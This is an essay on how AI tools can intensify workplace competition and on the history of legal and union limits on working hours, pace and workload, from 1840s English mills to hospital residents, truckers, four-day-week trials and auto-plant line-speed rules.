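AI can change each of the terms in the first condition, sometimes with perverse results. One term is the effort that extra output takes. Suppose that producing enough to win the promotion used to take 6 units of effort. Neither worker would try, because the better chance of winning is worth only 5, and both would go home on time with 5 each. If an AI tool halves the effort to 3, both do the extra work and end up worse off, with 2 each. If the effort falls to 1, both still do the extra work but end up with 4 each. The damage is greatest when extra output is just easy enough to tempt both workers.

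The pressure to work longer also depends on how precisely output is measured. A manager who judges people by general impression may barely notice an extra evening's work. If it raises the worker's chance of promotion from 50% to 70%, it is worth 2, less than the 3 the worker gives up to do it. If software counts and ranks everyone's output exactly, the same evening can make promotion certain, and it is worth 5. The software company described earlier already logged every pull request with a timestamp. Better measurement could also reduce the pressure. Law partners rely on hours because they can't easily judge quality, and a tool that helped them judge it would make a record of late nights less useful.

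Fear of losing the job also adds to the pressure. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, imagines a firm about to sack nine in ten of its programmers and keep the rest to manage the coding agents. To stay, a programmer has to out-code the others. Suppose keeping the job is worth 30 and the extra effort is a burden equal to 2. If everyone else makes the effort, a programmer who holds back is sure to be sacked, while one who joins in has a one-in-ten chance of staying, which is worth 3. So everyone makes the effort, even though the firm still sacks nine in ten.

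AI may also change the competition between workers by changing the gap in their abilities. In the signaling example, the more able worker works ten extra hours when the gap is 10. If the gap were 30, she would need fewer than five extra hours to stand out. A tool that helped the less able worker more, and narrowed the gap from 30 to 10, would therefore more than double the more able worker's extra hours. If the tool closed the gap completely, neither worker would need extra hours to signal her ability.

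AI can also make a signal stop working. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studied written proposals on a platform for freelance work. Before AI writing tools, a worker tailored a proposal better when she spent more time on it, and employers would pay more for workers whose proposals were better tailored. Once software could write the proposals, employers stopped paying extra. *Making Talk Cheap* estimates that when proposals no longer reveal anything, the ablest fifth of workers are hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. So AI can end one rat race without a new law, but the ablest workers lose out, much as they do under a cap.

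### The case against a common rule

The oldest objection is that people work longer because each hour earns more. Harford gives the example of a freelance programmer who can now do ten hours' work in two. She can afford to stop at lunch, but every further hour brings in five times as much, so economic theory doesn't predict whether she will work more or less. If she keeps working for the money, she is on the high-bonus side of the line and a cap would hurt her. The reply is that the bonus may not last. Harford compares her to one of the first alchemists to turn lead into gold, who should make as much as possible before everyone learns how and the price collapses. The Bangladeshi freelancers described earlier had already seen logo prices fall to a few dollars. Mill described the same pattern, in which people who choose long hours for extra pay end up working those hours without it.

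People also differ, and a common rule treats them alike. In the promotion example, suppose A gets a bonus of 1 for working long hours and B gets a bonus of 4. If both work long hours, A ends up with 3 and B with 6. A cap gives both 5, which helps A and hurts B. Frank faces the same problem with spending and prefers a tax to direct rules, modeled on pollution charges, because those who care most can pay and carry on. A charge of 5 on long hours would stop A and leave B working. That alone would hurt A, who would be certain to lose the promotion. But if the employer gives her the 5 that B pays, she has 5 and B still has 6, so A is better off than when both work long hours and B is no worse off. Few employers would know enough to set the charge this precisely, but the example shows that a hard cap isn't the only common rule available.

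Employers have their own reasons to offer better conditions. If overwork makes a job unpleasant and adds nothing useful, a firm that stops it should be able to hire good people for less. The ABA Journal reported that Chapman and Cutler in Chicago let associates choose between more hours for top pay and fewer hours for less, after finding that associates disagreed about which was better. BenefitsPRO (2023) described a firm with separate tracks of 1,600 and 1,900 billable hours. Such choices are a serious answer when employees compete within one firm, because the firm sets the terms of that competition and can change them.

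Offering a shorter track may not be enough. Choosing it may signal to the partners that an associate is less ambitious, so ambitious people avoid it even if they would like the hours. Kovvali and Masur (2025), in *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, add that workers find it hard to change jobs, since their skills may fit one firm and they may value its location or their colleagues. Few can foresee, when they take a job, how expectations will shift. Employers find it hard to cut wages, but they can quietly ask for more work at the same salary. That ability comes from the employer's power over workers, though, and would exist even if the staff did not compete with each other. A stronger union or more choice of jobs might then do as much good as a cap. Kovvali and Masur note that a union bargains for its typical member, while an employer without one mainly has to please the people most likely to leave,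 who may well be younger and more interested in money.

An employer can also reduce the reward for working longer than colleagues. The economist Claudia Goldin coined the phrase "greedy jobs" for work that pays disproportionately more to people who are always available. Harford cites her contrast between these jobs and those of pharmacists and vets, whose work and computer systems let one qualified person hand over to another. AI agents could keep the notes for such handovers, and someone who can hand over a case at six has less to gain from staying until nine.

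A cap on hours also affects customers. Suppose long hours do each worker 3 units of harm and bring a bonus worth 1, while customers gain 4 from each worker's extra output. A cap would leave each worker 2 better off and customers 4 worse off per worker. This is a strong argument against a cap when the workers are nurses or make software that people need. It is weaker when the customers are also competing with each other. When both sides in a lawsuit pay their lawyers to work through the weekend, much of what one client gains is the other's loss.

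A cap may also move the rivalry elsewhere. If the two workers can't work late, they might study at weekends, flatter the boss or buy Frank's expensive suits. This weakens the case for a cap but doesn't defeat it. If the substitute leaves each of them worse off by 1 instead of 3, they still gain 2 from the cap. But unpaid prompting at home, out of sight, could harm them more than the overtime did. Anyone proposing a limit should be able to name the most likely substitute and explain why it would do less harm than the overtime.

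Finally, positional competition can't fully explain working hours. If people worked mostly to get ahead of others, hours should have kept rising. Collins is sympathetic to Frank's argument, but finds in *Why do we work less?* (2012) that recent trends don't fit it neatly. Frank himself considers harm to others necessary but not sufficient to justify state intervention, because one must still ask whether the restriction would do more harm than the behavior.

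### When the rivals are firms

Sometimes employers are the ones who can't hold back. Kovvali and Masur give the example of a service firm that protects its staff by limiting when clients can reach them. A competitor promises round-the-clock availability and takes the clients. Changing the first firm's promotion rules won't help, because the pressure on its staff comes from the competitor.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, have worked out a model of such a race, in which firms compete by replacing workers with AI. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving. But laid-off workers spend less, and the firm shares that loss of sales with all its rivals. With the values the authors use for illustration, there are seven firms, a task costs 1 in wages or 0.30 with AI, and the saving is 0.70. Workers recover 30% of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits,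 and they would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so each automated task takes 0.35 out of the industry's sales. The firm that automated it bears a seventh of that, or 0.05. The trouble of fitting AI to a task rises steadily from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and each firm automates until the trouble cancels the gain:

share automated when each firm decides alone = 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65

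share that gives the firms the most profit together = 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35

When every firm automates 65% of its tasks, each firm's profit is higher than it was before AI by 1.6% of its old wage bill. At 35%, the gain would be 6.1% and fewer people would lose their jobs. Owners and workers would both be better off at 35%, but each firm would choose 65% even if it knew exactly what the others would do. If four of the seven firms agreed to limit automation, their best joint choice would be 50%, and the other three would still automate 65%.

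The remedy in the model is a tax of 0.30 on each automated task, equal to the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals. Taxing profits doesn't work, because a firm that keeps a fixed share of its profit still wants the largest profit. A basic income doesn't work either, because it raises sales by the same amount whatever any firm does. Giving workers shares in the firm only partly solves the problem.

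The result depends heavily on its assumptions. With a single firm there is no race, and if laid-off workers recover all their wages the problem disappears. If they find better-paid work, firms automate too little and the right policy is a subsidy. The assumption that workers spend half their income in one industry makes sense only if that industry is close to a whole economy. Law firms sell little to their own paralegals, so a tax agreed by law firms alone would have almost nothing to correct.

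Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also study the number of jobs and do not address how hard people work in them. An hours cap could worsen the race to automate that they describe. If a cap raised the cost of human work by a tenth, the saving from AI would grow, and each firm would automate about 75% of its tasks. A limit meant to protect workers from competing with one another could therefore leave fewer of them employed, which is a good reason to find out who the rivals are before choosing a remedy.

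### Signs to look for

The most useful evidence would come from asking workers both what they would do given what others do and what rule they would want for everyone. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked parents of teenagers both kinds of question. In their main experiment, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average amount was more than 60% higher at 80% use than at 20%. The researchers also told a random half of the parents about a trial in which students who had used AI freely did nearly 20% worse at quantitative reasoning once they lost access to it. These parents thought worse of AI but would pay just as much for it as the other parents. However, 57% of them preferred a world in which no student used it, compared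 with 44% of the others.

A union or an employer could copy the design. It would ask workers how many evenings a month they would work if a fifth of their colleagues worked evenings, and then if four-fifths did. Workers would then choose by secret ballot between the present arrangement and the same limit for everyone, with any loss of pay spelled out. If they would work more evenings when more colleagues do, but vote for the limit, there is strong evidence for a common rule. If they would work the evenings whatever others did, and vote against the limit, they probably want the work. The boss is the obstacle if they would gladly cut back alone but the boss won't let them.

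Existing surveys don't show whether lawyers would give up pay for shorter hours while their rivals kept working, or whether they would vote to bind everyone. In the survey that BenefitsPRO reports, 47.5% of young lawyers would trade some pay for fewer billable hours, as would 84.2% of the 2,377 associates in an unscientific poll for ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*. Firms that already offer a shorter track have better evidence in their own records. If plenty of people take it and still become partners, the market is already achieving what a rule would. If many say they want shorter hours but hardly anyone takes the track, and those who do never make partner, there is a problem that a rule could fix.

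Pay records help show which side of the bonus line workers are on. The comparison should cover earnings per unit of output and total earnings, before the tool arrived and a year or two later. If those who do more still earn more, and the rest have lost nothing, the extra work is probably worth having. If everyone does more for the same pay as before, they have ended up where Mill expected his ten-hour workers to. It also helps to know when targets changed. Targets that rise within weeks of somebody's record month point to a ratchet, which a promise to freeze the norm could stop.

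If competition between firms causes the pressure, a firm that stopped answering clients overnight should have lost some of them to competitors, and its managers will know whether it did. If they say they would gladly stop provided their competitors had to stop too, it is worth asking them to say so in public, since the claim is easy to make in private. A tax office has no competitors, so if it doubles its clerks' targets because software drafts the letters, the clerks need to bargain with the tax office, which is more direct than a rule for the whole economy.

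## Choosing what to limit: hours, pace or workload

Even when everyone in a group would welcome a common rule, somebody has to decide what it will restrict. Hours are the obvious choice, because anyone can read a clock, but hours laws are prone to displacement. If the law shortens the day and the employer still wants the old output, it is easy to work out how much faster people would have to produce:

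rise in output per hour needed to keep the old output = (old hours ÷ new hours) − 1

Unless the employer hires more people or accepts less output, hourly output must rise by 9% when a twelve-hour day is cut to eleven hours, and by 25% when a five-day week is cut to four days of the same length. Some of that increase may come from workers being less tired, and some from better machines. The remainder has to come from people working harder. Output records show only the total increase, not how much of it came from extra strain.

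### The English mills

In 1844, while Parliament was debating a working day of less than twelve hours, mill owners insisted that they could not get more work out of each hour. Almost all of them said that their overlookers already made sure nobody lost any time, and that it was "an absurdity" to expect much from closer attention.

On 20 April 1844, a mill owner named Robert Gardner cut the day from twelve hours to eleven at his two large factories in Preston. About a year later he was getting the same output at the same cost, and his workers were earning as much in eleven hours as they had in twelve. Karl Marx reprinted the result in *Capital Volume One*, alongside reports by factory inspectors and speeches in Parliament. Marx was building a case against the mill owners, but much of his evidence comes from officials and from owners like Gardner.

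The weaving room gives the clearest evidence from the trial because only the hours changed there. Average weekly wages rose from 10 shillings 1½ pence before the change to 10 shillings 3½ pence in the ten weeks after it. If Gardner kept the same piece rates, the weavers were producing about 11% more per hour. In the spinning and carding rooms, he also ran the machines 2% faster, so Marx left those rooms out. But the faster machines account for less than a quarter of the 9% increase in hourly output that the spinners needed to maintain their total output.

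The wage figures don't show how much of the weavers' 11% gain came from rest and how much from effort. An hour less in a mill must have left people fresher. But the weavers also had reasons to work harder, because they were paid by the piece and Parliament was debating a shorter day, whose opponents would have been helped by a failed trial. Marx put the gain down to steadier work and less wasted time, which could result from either rest or effort. Whatever the mixture, the weavers had the same pay and an extra free hour every day, and plenty of people would accept that even if they had to work harder for it.

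In 1845 the factory inspector Leonard Horner reasoned that eleven hours of work couldn't produce as much as twelve, because a competent owner would already have found the fastest speed that didn't break threads and spoil the cloth. Ten years later, he quoted this prediction to show how badly he had underrated the capacity of both machines and people to go faster.

Parliament passed the Ten Hours' Act in 1847. In 1852 the engineer James Nasmyth told Horner that steam engines were doing at least 50% more work for the same weight of machinery, and that some old engines had doubled their power. A report that Marx quotes credits the shorter day with prompting such improvements, and says that mills produced at least as much in ten hours as they used to in twelve. Marx also compares spindle speeds on two types of spinning machine in 1839 and 1862. They rose from 4,500 to 5,000 turns a minute on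 the throstle, and from 5,000 to 6,000 on the mule.

These spindle figures are weaker evidence than they look. They start eight years before the act, and mill machinery was already getting faster. Power looms ran at 60 picks a minute (a pick is one pass of the thread across the cloth) in 1819 and at 140 in 1842. That is also a span of 23 years, and for the first fourteen of them mills widely evaded the few rules on hours. Looms and spindles are different machines, so subtracting one trend from the other wouldn't give the effect of the law. Without the act, owners might well have installed the faster spindles and kept the twelve-hour day.

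The number of machines per worker is better evidence of strain. In 1863 an MP named Ferrand told the Commons, on behalf of workers' delegates from sixteen districts, that one person with two helpers used to mind two looms, but that one person now minded three without helpers, and some minded four. In silk mills, spindles rose by 27% between 1856 and 1862 while the workforce fell by 7%, so each worker had about 36% more spindles to look after in the same length of working day. Some of this increase may have been painless, because devices that stopped a loom when its bobbin ran out were spreading, and those looms needed less watching. But one of the official reports that Marx quotes linked the exhausting work of minding faster machines to high mortality from lung disease, and the inspectors supported the acts. The law had fixed the length of the day but let owners decide how many looms each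 worker minded.

### Doctors, truckers and the four-day week

American hospitals have repeated the experiment with better records. In 2003 the body that accredits training programs for junior doctors, known as residents, limited them to 80 hours a week and 24-hour shifts, with up to six more hours for certain duties. In 2011 it cut the shifts of first-year residents, or interns, to 16 hours. The systematic review *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* reports that the body later withdrew the 16-hour limit after evidence that it disrupted teams and led to more patient handovers.

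The 2011 rule did not require hospitals to give interns fewer patients. Srijan Sen, a psychiatrist who has tracked thousands of interns to study stress, compared 2,323 interns from 51 programs, some who started just before the rule and others who started under it. Average reported hours fell from 67.0 to 64.3 a week. The interns under the rule slept about as long as their predecessors and were just as depressed, and the share who worried that they had made a serious medical error rose from 19.9% to 23.3%. In Psychiatric News' *Are Duty-Hour Changes Having Desired Effect?*, Sen attributed the results to hospitals expecting interns to do the same work in less time. The two groups were made up of different people who reported their own errors, so a rise of a few points is weak evidence of harm. The lack of any benefit is more informative, although a cut of under three hours a week was unlikely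 to make a large difference.

*The effect of reducing maximum shift lengths to 16 hours* (Theobald, Stover and colleagues, 2013) compared the work of 47 interns at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in 2010 with that of 50 in 2011, after maximum shifts fell from 30 hours to 16. The average intern's patient count rose from 118 to 140, and the number of full patient assessments they wrote rose from 73 to 88. Theobald and colleagues took this as good news because they were checking whether interns were losing experience. The increases are more worrying as a measure of workload, though the patient count probably overstates the change. Shorter shifts mean more handovers, and a patient who passes between two interns is counted once for each. Handovers explain less of the 20% rise in assessments, which interns mostly write when a patient arrives.

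A hospital can also cut the work along with the hours. Thorp, Dattalo and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation of 2011 Duty Hours Regulations through a Workload Reduction Strategy*, followed 58 interns at an institution that did so. New admissions per intern fell from 182 a year to 157. Scores on a standard test of medical knowledge did not decline, and readmissions among the interns' patients fell from 21.2% to 19.1%, a bigger drop than in the hospital as a whole. Some of the load shifted even here, as clinic visits per intern rose from 57 to 65. The study had no random assignment and didn't measure how the interns felt, and somebody else presumably admitted the patients they no longer saw. Still, limiting both hours and workload gave the most encouraging result in this group.

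Many truck drivers in the United States ignored the limit on their hours. In December 2017 the country kept the limit but began requiring nearly all of them to replace paper logs, which are easy to falsify, with electronic devices that record driving time. Supply-chain researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied four million roadside inspections from January 2017 to September 2018. Their comparison group was eight large trucking companies that had installed the devices years earlier, according to University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

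Once enforcement of the electronic logging device mandate became strict, the share of inspections that found a deliberate hours violation fell from 10.6% to 6.0% among drivers who owned a single truck. But *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an MHL News article by three researchers, reports that the same drivers' violations for speeding, tailgating and other unsafe driving rose 43%, from 248 a week to 356. Their published study estimates a smaller rise of 26%. Unsafe driving barely changed at the large companies. Most drivers are paid by what they deliver, so those who can no longer falsify their hours have a reason to drive faster in the time they have. Balthrop said in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* (2021) that more drivers seemed to be squeezing their routes into the permitted time.

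It is less clear whether the roads became more dangerous. Crashes involving single-truck owners rose by 11.6%, but Scott and colleagues claim only that crashes did not fall and may have risen. Elking (2022) also found no reduction in road deaths from the mandate, which the government had expected to prevent 1,844 crashes a year.

Adding a pace limit may not be enough to prevent displacement. Truckers already had a speed limit as well as an hours limit, but the new device recorded only hours, so drivers under pressure turned to speeding because that rule was easier to break. Something similar could happen in an office that records hours exactly but has only a vague rule about reasonable workloads.

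Four-day weeks look like the exception. In the trials run by the campaign group 4 Day Week Global, staff work 80% of their usual time for full pay, and some sign a pledge to keep up their full output. For about eight weeks beforehand, the organisers help each employer cut unnecessary meetings and other low-value work, which may limit displacement. Fan, Schor and colleagues (2023), in *Does work time reduction improve workers' well-being?*, surveyed 2,134 employees in 123 organisations before and after six-month trials. Average hours fell from 39.1 to 34.5 a week, and burnout fell from 2.77 to 2.35 on a five-point scale. Fan said in Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* that she had feared people would rush to get everything done and end up worse off, but that the data did not show this.

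People whose hours fell most also reported the biggest drops in work intensity. But lower intensity could easily have led to the shorter hours, so this does not prove that shorter hours make work less intense. Someone whose job became easier could take all of Friday off, while a colleague who was still overloaded came in. About a quarter of the employees did not cut their hours at all.

The British trial has the most direct figures on pace. Hours fell from 38 to 34 a week, and 78% of staff said their workload had stayed the same. Doing the same work in the shorter week would take about 12% more output per hour. According to Autonomy's *The UK's four-day week pilot*, 62% of staff thought the pace of work had gone up and 2% thought it had gone down. Yet their average rating of how intense their work was barely changed, from 3.64 out of five before the trial to 3.69 after it. Both results may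 be right if an hour without meetings goes faster but is less tiring. A year later, in Autonomy's *The UK's four-day week pilot one year on*, the score for working at very high speed and to tight deadlines was 3.39, slightly below the 3.49 recorded before the trial.

Autonomy, a think tank, helped run the British trial, and every employer in it had volunteered. Staff who found the pace unbearable may have left before the follow-up survey. Even so, the employees in these trials did better than the interns, most likely because their employers removed some work first. Results can be worse where employers skip that step. Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026) reports that the staffing firm dropped its four-day mandate after some staff worked longer days from Monday to Thursday, burned out, and secretly worked on Fridays too.

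That is close to a compressed week, which fits the same hours into fewer days. Fleming (2026), in *Reduce or compress?*, compared shorter and compressed weeks using British panel data, which follow the same people over time. Shorter weeks were associated with better well-being. Compressed weeks were associated with worse well-being among women, though less so among those with a lot of control over their schedules. Early and Gordon, in *A 4-Day Work Week Sounds Great. How Do We Get One?*, add the union objection that managers in voluntary schemes still expect five days' work in four and can take back what they grant. Some British employers made the day off depend on finishing the work. At one that monitored productivity as a condition, some staff preferred to keep working five days.

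### One developer and three limits

Suppose a software developer makes 10 changes to a program in a 40-hour week. Her employer brings in AI tools and doubles the norm to 20 changes, but the tools make her only one and a half times as fast. With the same effort as before, she can make 15 changes a week. To meet the new norm, she would have to work about 53 hours or put a third more effort into each of her 40 hours.

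A hard cap of 40 hours rules out the 53-hour week but leaves the norm at 20 changes. To meet it, she can try to work a third harder or do worse work, which may well be easier. If 40 minutes of each change goes on testing, she can skip the tests, finish each change in two hours and deliver all 20 in 40 hours. Neither the hours record nor the count of changes would look wrong. Under a European-style cap of 48 hours, she could make 18 changes at the old effort, still two short of the norm.

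A pace limit might forbid the employer to ask for more than 15 changes per 40 hours. By itself, this has the opposite gap to an hours cap, because it allows longer hours at the same pace. For example, 20 changes in 53 hours is about the permitted pace. Adding a 40-hour weekly cap would limit the employer to 15 changes a week. But changes can grow, and if each one becomes a third bigger, 15 of them contain as much work as 20 did. A pace limit also goes out of date. If next year's tools double her original speed, 15 changes will take her 30 hours, and the employer will want to raise the limit to 20.

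Someone also has to check the changes. Suppose one reviewer serves two developers and spends two hours on each change. Under the old norm, 20 changes arrived each week and filled the reviewer's 40 hours. Under the new norm, 40 arrive and each gets one hour. A limit of 20 changes a week per reviewer would restore the two hours, but the employer would then have to hire a second reviewer, let a queue build up, or let software do some of the checking, as the company that doubled its output did. The limit would not prevent the last option unless the rule also specified which changes a person must check.

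The review limit helps the developers only if the employer counts approved changes, because the norm of 20 is otherwise untouched. Two developers can then get 20 changes approved between them, which is the old norm of 10 each, and nobody has to decide how fast a developer should work. The drawback is that the developers compete for the reviewer's time, so each has a reason to submit early or stay late to get ahead of the other in the queue.

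| Rule | What the employer can still ask | Where the pressure may go |
|---|---|---|
| 40-hour cap | 20 changes in 40 hours | a third more effort, or skipped tests |
| Pace limit of 15 changes per 40 hours | 20 changes in 53 hours | evenings and weekends |
| Cap and pace limit together | 15 changes in 40 hours | bigger changes, unlogged work |
| 20 reviews a week per reviewer | 20 submitted changes per developer | developers' hours and effort, a queue, software review |

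For this team, a weekly cap on hours plus a limit on review load would probably be sensible. Review load would be measured in expected hours of checking, so that bigger changes count for more. A pace limit on the developers looks like the worst option, because it needs a standard unit of work, which programming doesn't have, and would have to be reset with every new AI model. The best choice could differ for claims clerks or warehouse pickers, whose tasks are more alike.

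### Stopping a mill and stopping an agent

Mill owners could speed up their machines, but they still needed people to tend them. In Marx's account, a single engine drove all the machines in a mill, and the workers who ran them relied on attendants, almost all children, to feed in material. When the law sent the attendants home, the other workers could not easily carry on, and running a steam engine for half a mill wasted coal. A limit on some workers' hours could therefore stop the whole mill. Owners tried to get round this by working the protected workers in relays, which was easy because the machinery kept running whoever was tending it. Gardner's shorter day also saved him an hour's coal and gas, so he had a reason to shut everything down when people left.

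AI agents depend much less on a particular person being present. An agent that writes code at two in the morning doesn't need an attendant for every step, and its owner pays for the computing it uses, so there is no large engine to keep running for just a few machines. OpenAI's research agents already run for far longer than its researchers work, and a law that cut the researchers' day by two hours would not, by itself, stop any of the agents.

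Requiring human approval can restore the link between working hours and output. Suppose agents produce 20 changes a night, five nights a week, and a reviewer takes two hours to check each. In a 40-hour week the reviewer clears 20 of the 100. If a person must approve every change before it goes into use, the team ships 20 a week however many agents it runs, and a 32-hour cap would bring that down to 16. If the firm may ship without approval, it ships all 100, and capping the reviewer's hours doesn't change output. As with the mill children, limiting the reviewer's hours holds back production only if production can't go on without the reviewer.

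In this example, requiring approval would leave customers without 80 changes a week. That would be easy to justify for software that controls a medical device, but hard to justify just to protect a reviewer's evenings. A rule-maker can still limit reviewers' workload where no law requires their approval, but should expect employers to use fewer reviewers. That isn't always bad for workers, because a check that adds nothing wastes their time.

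Overload is also harder to see in review work than it was in a mill. Horner pointed out that a mill owner who ran the machines too fast soon found out, because threads broke and the cloth was bad, and he had to slow down. A reviewer with too much to read can just click approve, as many at the company that doubled its output seem to have done. An employer could check for this by slipping a few known faults into the queue each month and counting how many the reviewers catch. If the count drops as the queue grows, the load is too high.

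## Limiting pace directly: stopwatches, machine loads and staffing ratios

A limit on pace or workload needs a number, such as parts per hour, looms per weaver or patients per nurse, and people can argue about that number indefinitely. Hours laws avoid most of this dispute because an hour is the same length for everyone. Even so, workers and legislators have tried to limit effort for more than a century. Some of their limits lasted for decades and others failed within a year or so.

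### The stopwatch at the Watertown Arsenal

The American engineer Frederick Taylor believed that workers deliberately held down their output. He wanted managers to time each part of a job with a stopwatch, calculate how long the whole job should take, and pay a bonus to workers who met that time. The US Army liked his ideas. Some officers tried them in government arsenals on their own initiative and met almost no resistance from workers, according to a Swedish essay, *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020).

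In August 1911, a foundry worker at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts refused to work against a stopwatch, and his refusal set off a walkout, according to the IWW's *Scientific Management in Action*, which describes Hugh Aitken's history of the dispute. The strike lasted about a week. A House committee later questioned Taylor at length, and in 1915 Congress barred the use of army budget money for time studies of employees or bonuses on top of regular wages.

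The ban set no numerical limit on pace. It removed one way of measuring effort and one way of paying for it, but a foreman could still set a norm from old records or by eye, and could still tell people to hurry. It may even have made some norms harder to dispute, since a worker who thought a norm was too high had no timings to cite. The ban was easy to police, though, because anyone on the shop floor could see a man with a stopwatch.

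The ban also depended on careful drafting. *Labor Law Crippled by A Blunder*, an October report from Washington in Utah Digital Newspapers, described it as practically inoperative because Congress had left out a link in the legislation. Because the ban was a condition on spending, Congress also had to keep renewing it.

Historians usually say that the ban ended in 1949. That May, Congressman Fogarty introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 4839* (1949), which would have stopped the Navy from hiring anyone to time its employees' jobs "with a stop watch or other time-measuring device". It would also have ended bonuses for Navy workers, except as rewards for useful suggestions. The bill suggests that supporters of the ban no longer trusted the budget clause to enforce it. If the 1949 date is right, the clause had lasted 34 years, although Congress could have dropped it in any year.

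A similar ban would be much harder to write now. Office software records the time of every message and document edit, usually for reasons unrelated to pace, so a ban on time-measuring devices would cover most office equipment. A ban on using those records to set norms would be narrower, but workers could not see whether a manager was breaking it.

### Forty hours and more looms

From the 1920s, managers in Southern cotton mills gave each worker more machines to mind or more duties, a practice workers called the stretch-out. NCpedia's *Textile Strike of 1934* describes outsiders who came into the mills and timed workers' every movement, including breaks. Some managers banned breaks, even trips to the restroom, according to the North Carolina History Project's *Textile Strike of 1934*.

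In 1933 the federal government asked each industry to agree on a code of fair competition. The cotton code capped the week at forty hours, set a minimum wage of $12 a week for southern mill hands, and gave workers the right to organize. Many workers expected it to end the stretch-out too, as Macmillan's *Seeking the American Promise* recounts.

A cap on hours and a minimum wage together gave owners a reason to assign each weaver more looms. If a weaver earns $12 a week and minds 20 looms, her wage costs the owner 60 cents per loom. If she minds 30 looms for the same $12, it costs 40 cents. The owner couldn't lengthen the week or cut the wage below the minimum, so the number of looms was the easiest thing left to change.

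According to TIME's *Idle Answer*, the code forbade "unreasonable" stretch-outs. But complaints went to the manufacturers who ran the code, so they decided what was unreasonable. In the year before the 1934 strike, they received nearly 4,000 complaints, investigated 96 and settled one in a worker's favor. A weaver with a good case therefore had almost no chance of winning it, though the figures don't show how many weavers had too many looms, because the complaints also covered wage cuts and the firing of union supporters.

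Facing South's *Would You Let Us Starve To Death* (1987) argues that the poorly enforced code encouraged the stretch-out everywhere. The code certainly gave owners an incentive, but the stretch-out had already caused walkouts in the late 1920s, and owners who were losing money in the Depression had other reasons to cut labor costs. TIME's *Workings of Peace* reports that a board of inquiry under John Winant, which President Roosevelt appointed during the strike, found that working conditions had vastly improved under the code. People may well have worked shorter weeks for better pay but worked harder during each hour.

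Membership of the United Textile Workers rose from 15,000 in early 1933 to 270,000 by August 1934, and the union called a national strike that September. *Lessons of the Great National Textile Strike* (Reeve, 1934), a partisan account in a Communist magazine, put the number of strikers at 500,000. The union's demands included forty hours' pay for thirty hours' work. That would have made each hour of labor a third more expensive and given owners more reason to assign each worker more looms, unless a rule also limited machine loads.

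The Winant board found the complaints system wholly ineffective and called for an impartial body to replace it, writing that "investigation of labor complaints against management by management itself cannot be defended" (quoted in TIME's *Labor Claims Credit*). The strikers got no numerical limit on workloads. The board recommended no change in hours or wages, and the owners promised only to discuss grievances. There was little time to see whether the new body would work, because the Supreme Court struck down the law behind the codes in May 1935.

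### Line speed at General Motors

Unlike the mill hands, American auto workers had a union that could stop production over a single dispute. UAW's *GM 2023 National Agreement* (2023), the contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers, lets managers set production standards, the amount of work they expect from each job in a given time. The general test, that standards must be fair and respect "the reasonable working capacities of normal operators", is as vague as the cotton code's. The contract then adds more specific rules that are much harder to argue with.

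One of them bars managers from running an assembly line faster than the speed they have staffed it for, either to get more cars or to make up for a breakdown. If a line that builds 60 cars an hour stops for twelve minutes, it loses 12 cars. Recovering them in the next hour would mean running at 72 cars an hour, which would give each worker 50 seconds per car instead of 60. The company can schedule extra time to build the 12 cars or add people to the line, but it can't make the same workers work faster. Under a similar rule, when more cars than usual need extra work, managers must adjust the tasks, the number of people, the spacing of the cars or the speed.

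Another rule deals with new technology. The contract breaks an assembly job into small steps called elements, each with its own time. When a new tool or method changes one element, managers may change the time for that element only.

This rule would transfer rather well to office work. The insurance clerk described earlier settled 20 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 24 minutes, until a tool that drafts letters saved her four minutes on each. Under the GM rule, her employer could re-time the letters and expect 24 claims a day. It could not expect 30, because she would then have only 16 minutes per claim and would have to cut another four minutes from steps the tool hadn't changed, such as reading the file. The rule is weaker when a tool changes most of the steps, as some AI tools do, because the employer may then re-time nearly the whole job.

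Workers can contest a standard. A union representative may examine the job and ask for its elements in writing. The supervisor has about ten working days to answer. If the union appeals, the two sides meet, and management must reply in writing within five working days of the meeting. When they settle, either side can have the job's elements and line speed recorded, and that record becomes the starting point for the next dispute. If managers haven't set a standard for a job, they can't discipline a worker for low output if the worker does the job properly at a normal pace.

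The last stage is unusual because the neutral umpire, who settles most disputes under the contract, cannot decide whether a production standard is too high. The union may instead strike over the standard while the contract is in force, after at least five days of talks at a late stage of the grievance procedure and five working days' notice. In return, the union promises not to organize slowdowns or restrict production. Workers at GM's plant in Lordstown, Ohio, struck for 22 days in 1972 over job cuts on a line that built about 100 cars an hour, giving each worker 36 seconds per car.

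Strikes are expensive for the strikers, so a union will save them for serious cases and may never strike over small increases in pace. The threat also depends on how much a stoppage hurts the employer. One idle assembly line can hold up other plants, but if a team of reviewers walked out while the company's AI agents kept working and software approved the results, the employer might hardly notice.

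### Five minutes an hour in German metalworking

Metalworkers in part of southwest Germany won a different kind of limit in October 1973, after a strike. Their union's agreement with employers, *Lohnrahmentarifvertrag II* (IG Metall, 1973), gave piece workers at least five minutes of recovery time every hour and at least three more for personal needs, both paid at their average piece-rate earnings. Workers nicknamed the five minutes after Franz Steinkühler, who negotiated for the union.

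These minutes limit output directly, because the employer has to include them in the time it allows for each job. They add up to 64 minutes in an eight-hour shift, so if a part takes two minutes, the norm falls from 240 parts to 208. Nobody needs to decide how tired a worker is, and a supervisor can't claim that a certain job needs no rest. The employer can save some of the minutes by counting interruptions, such as a wait for materials, as recovery. This is allowed if the interruption regularly follows a period of strain and the worker demonstrably gets some rest from it.

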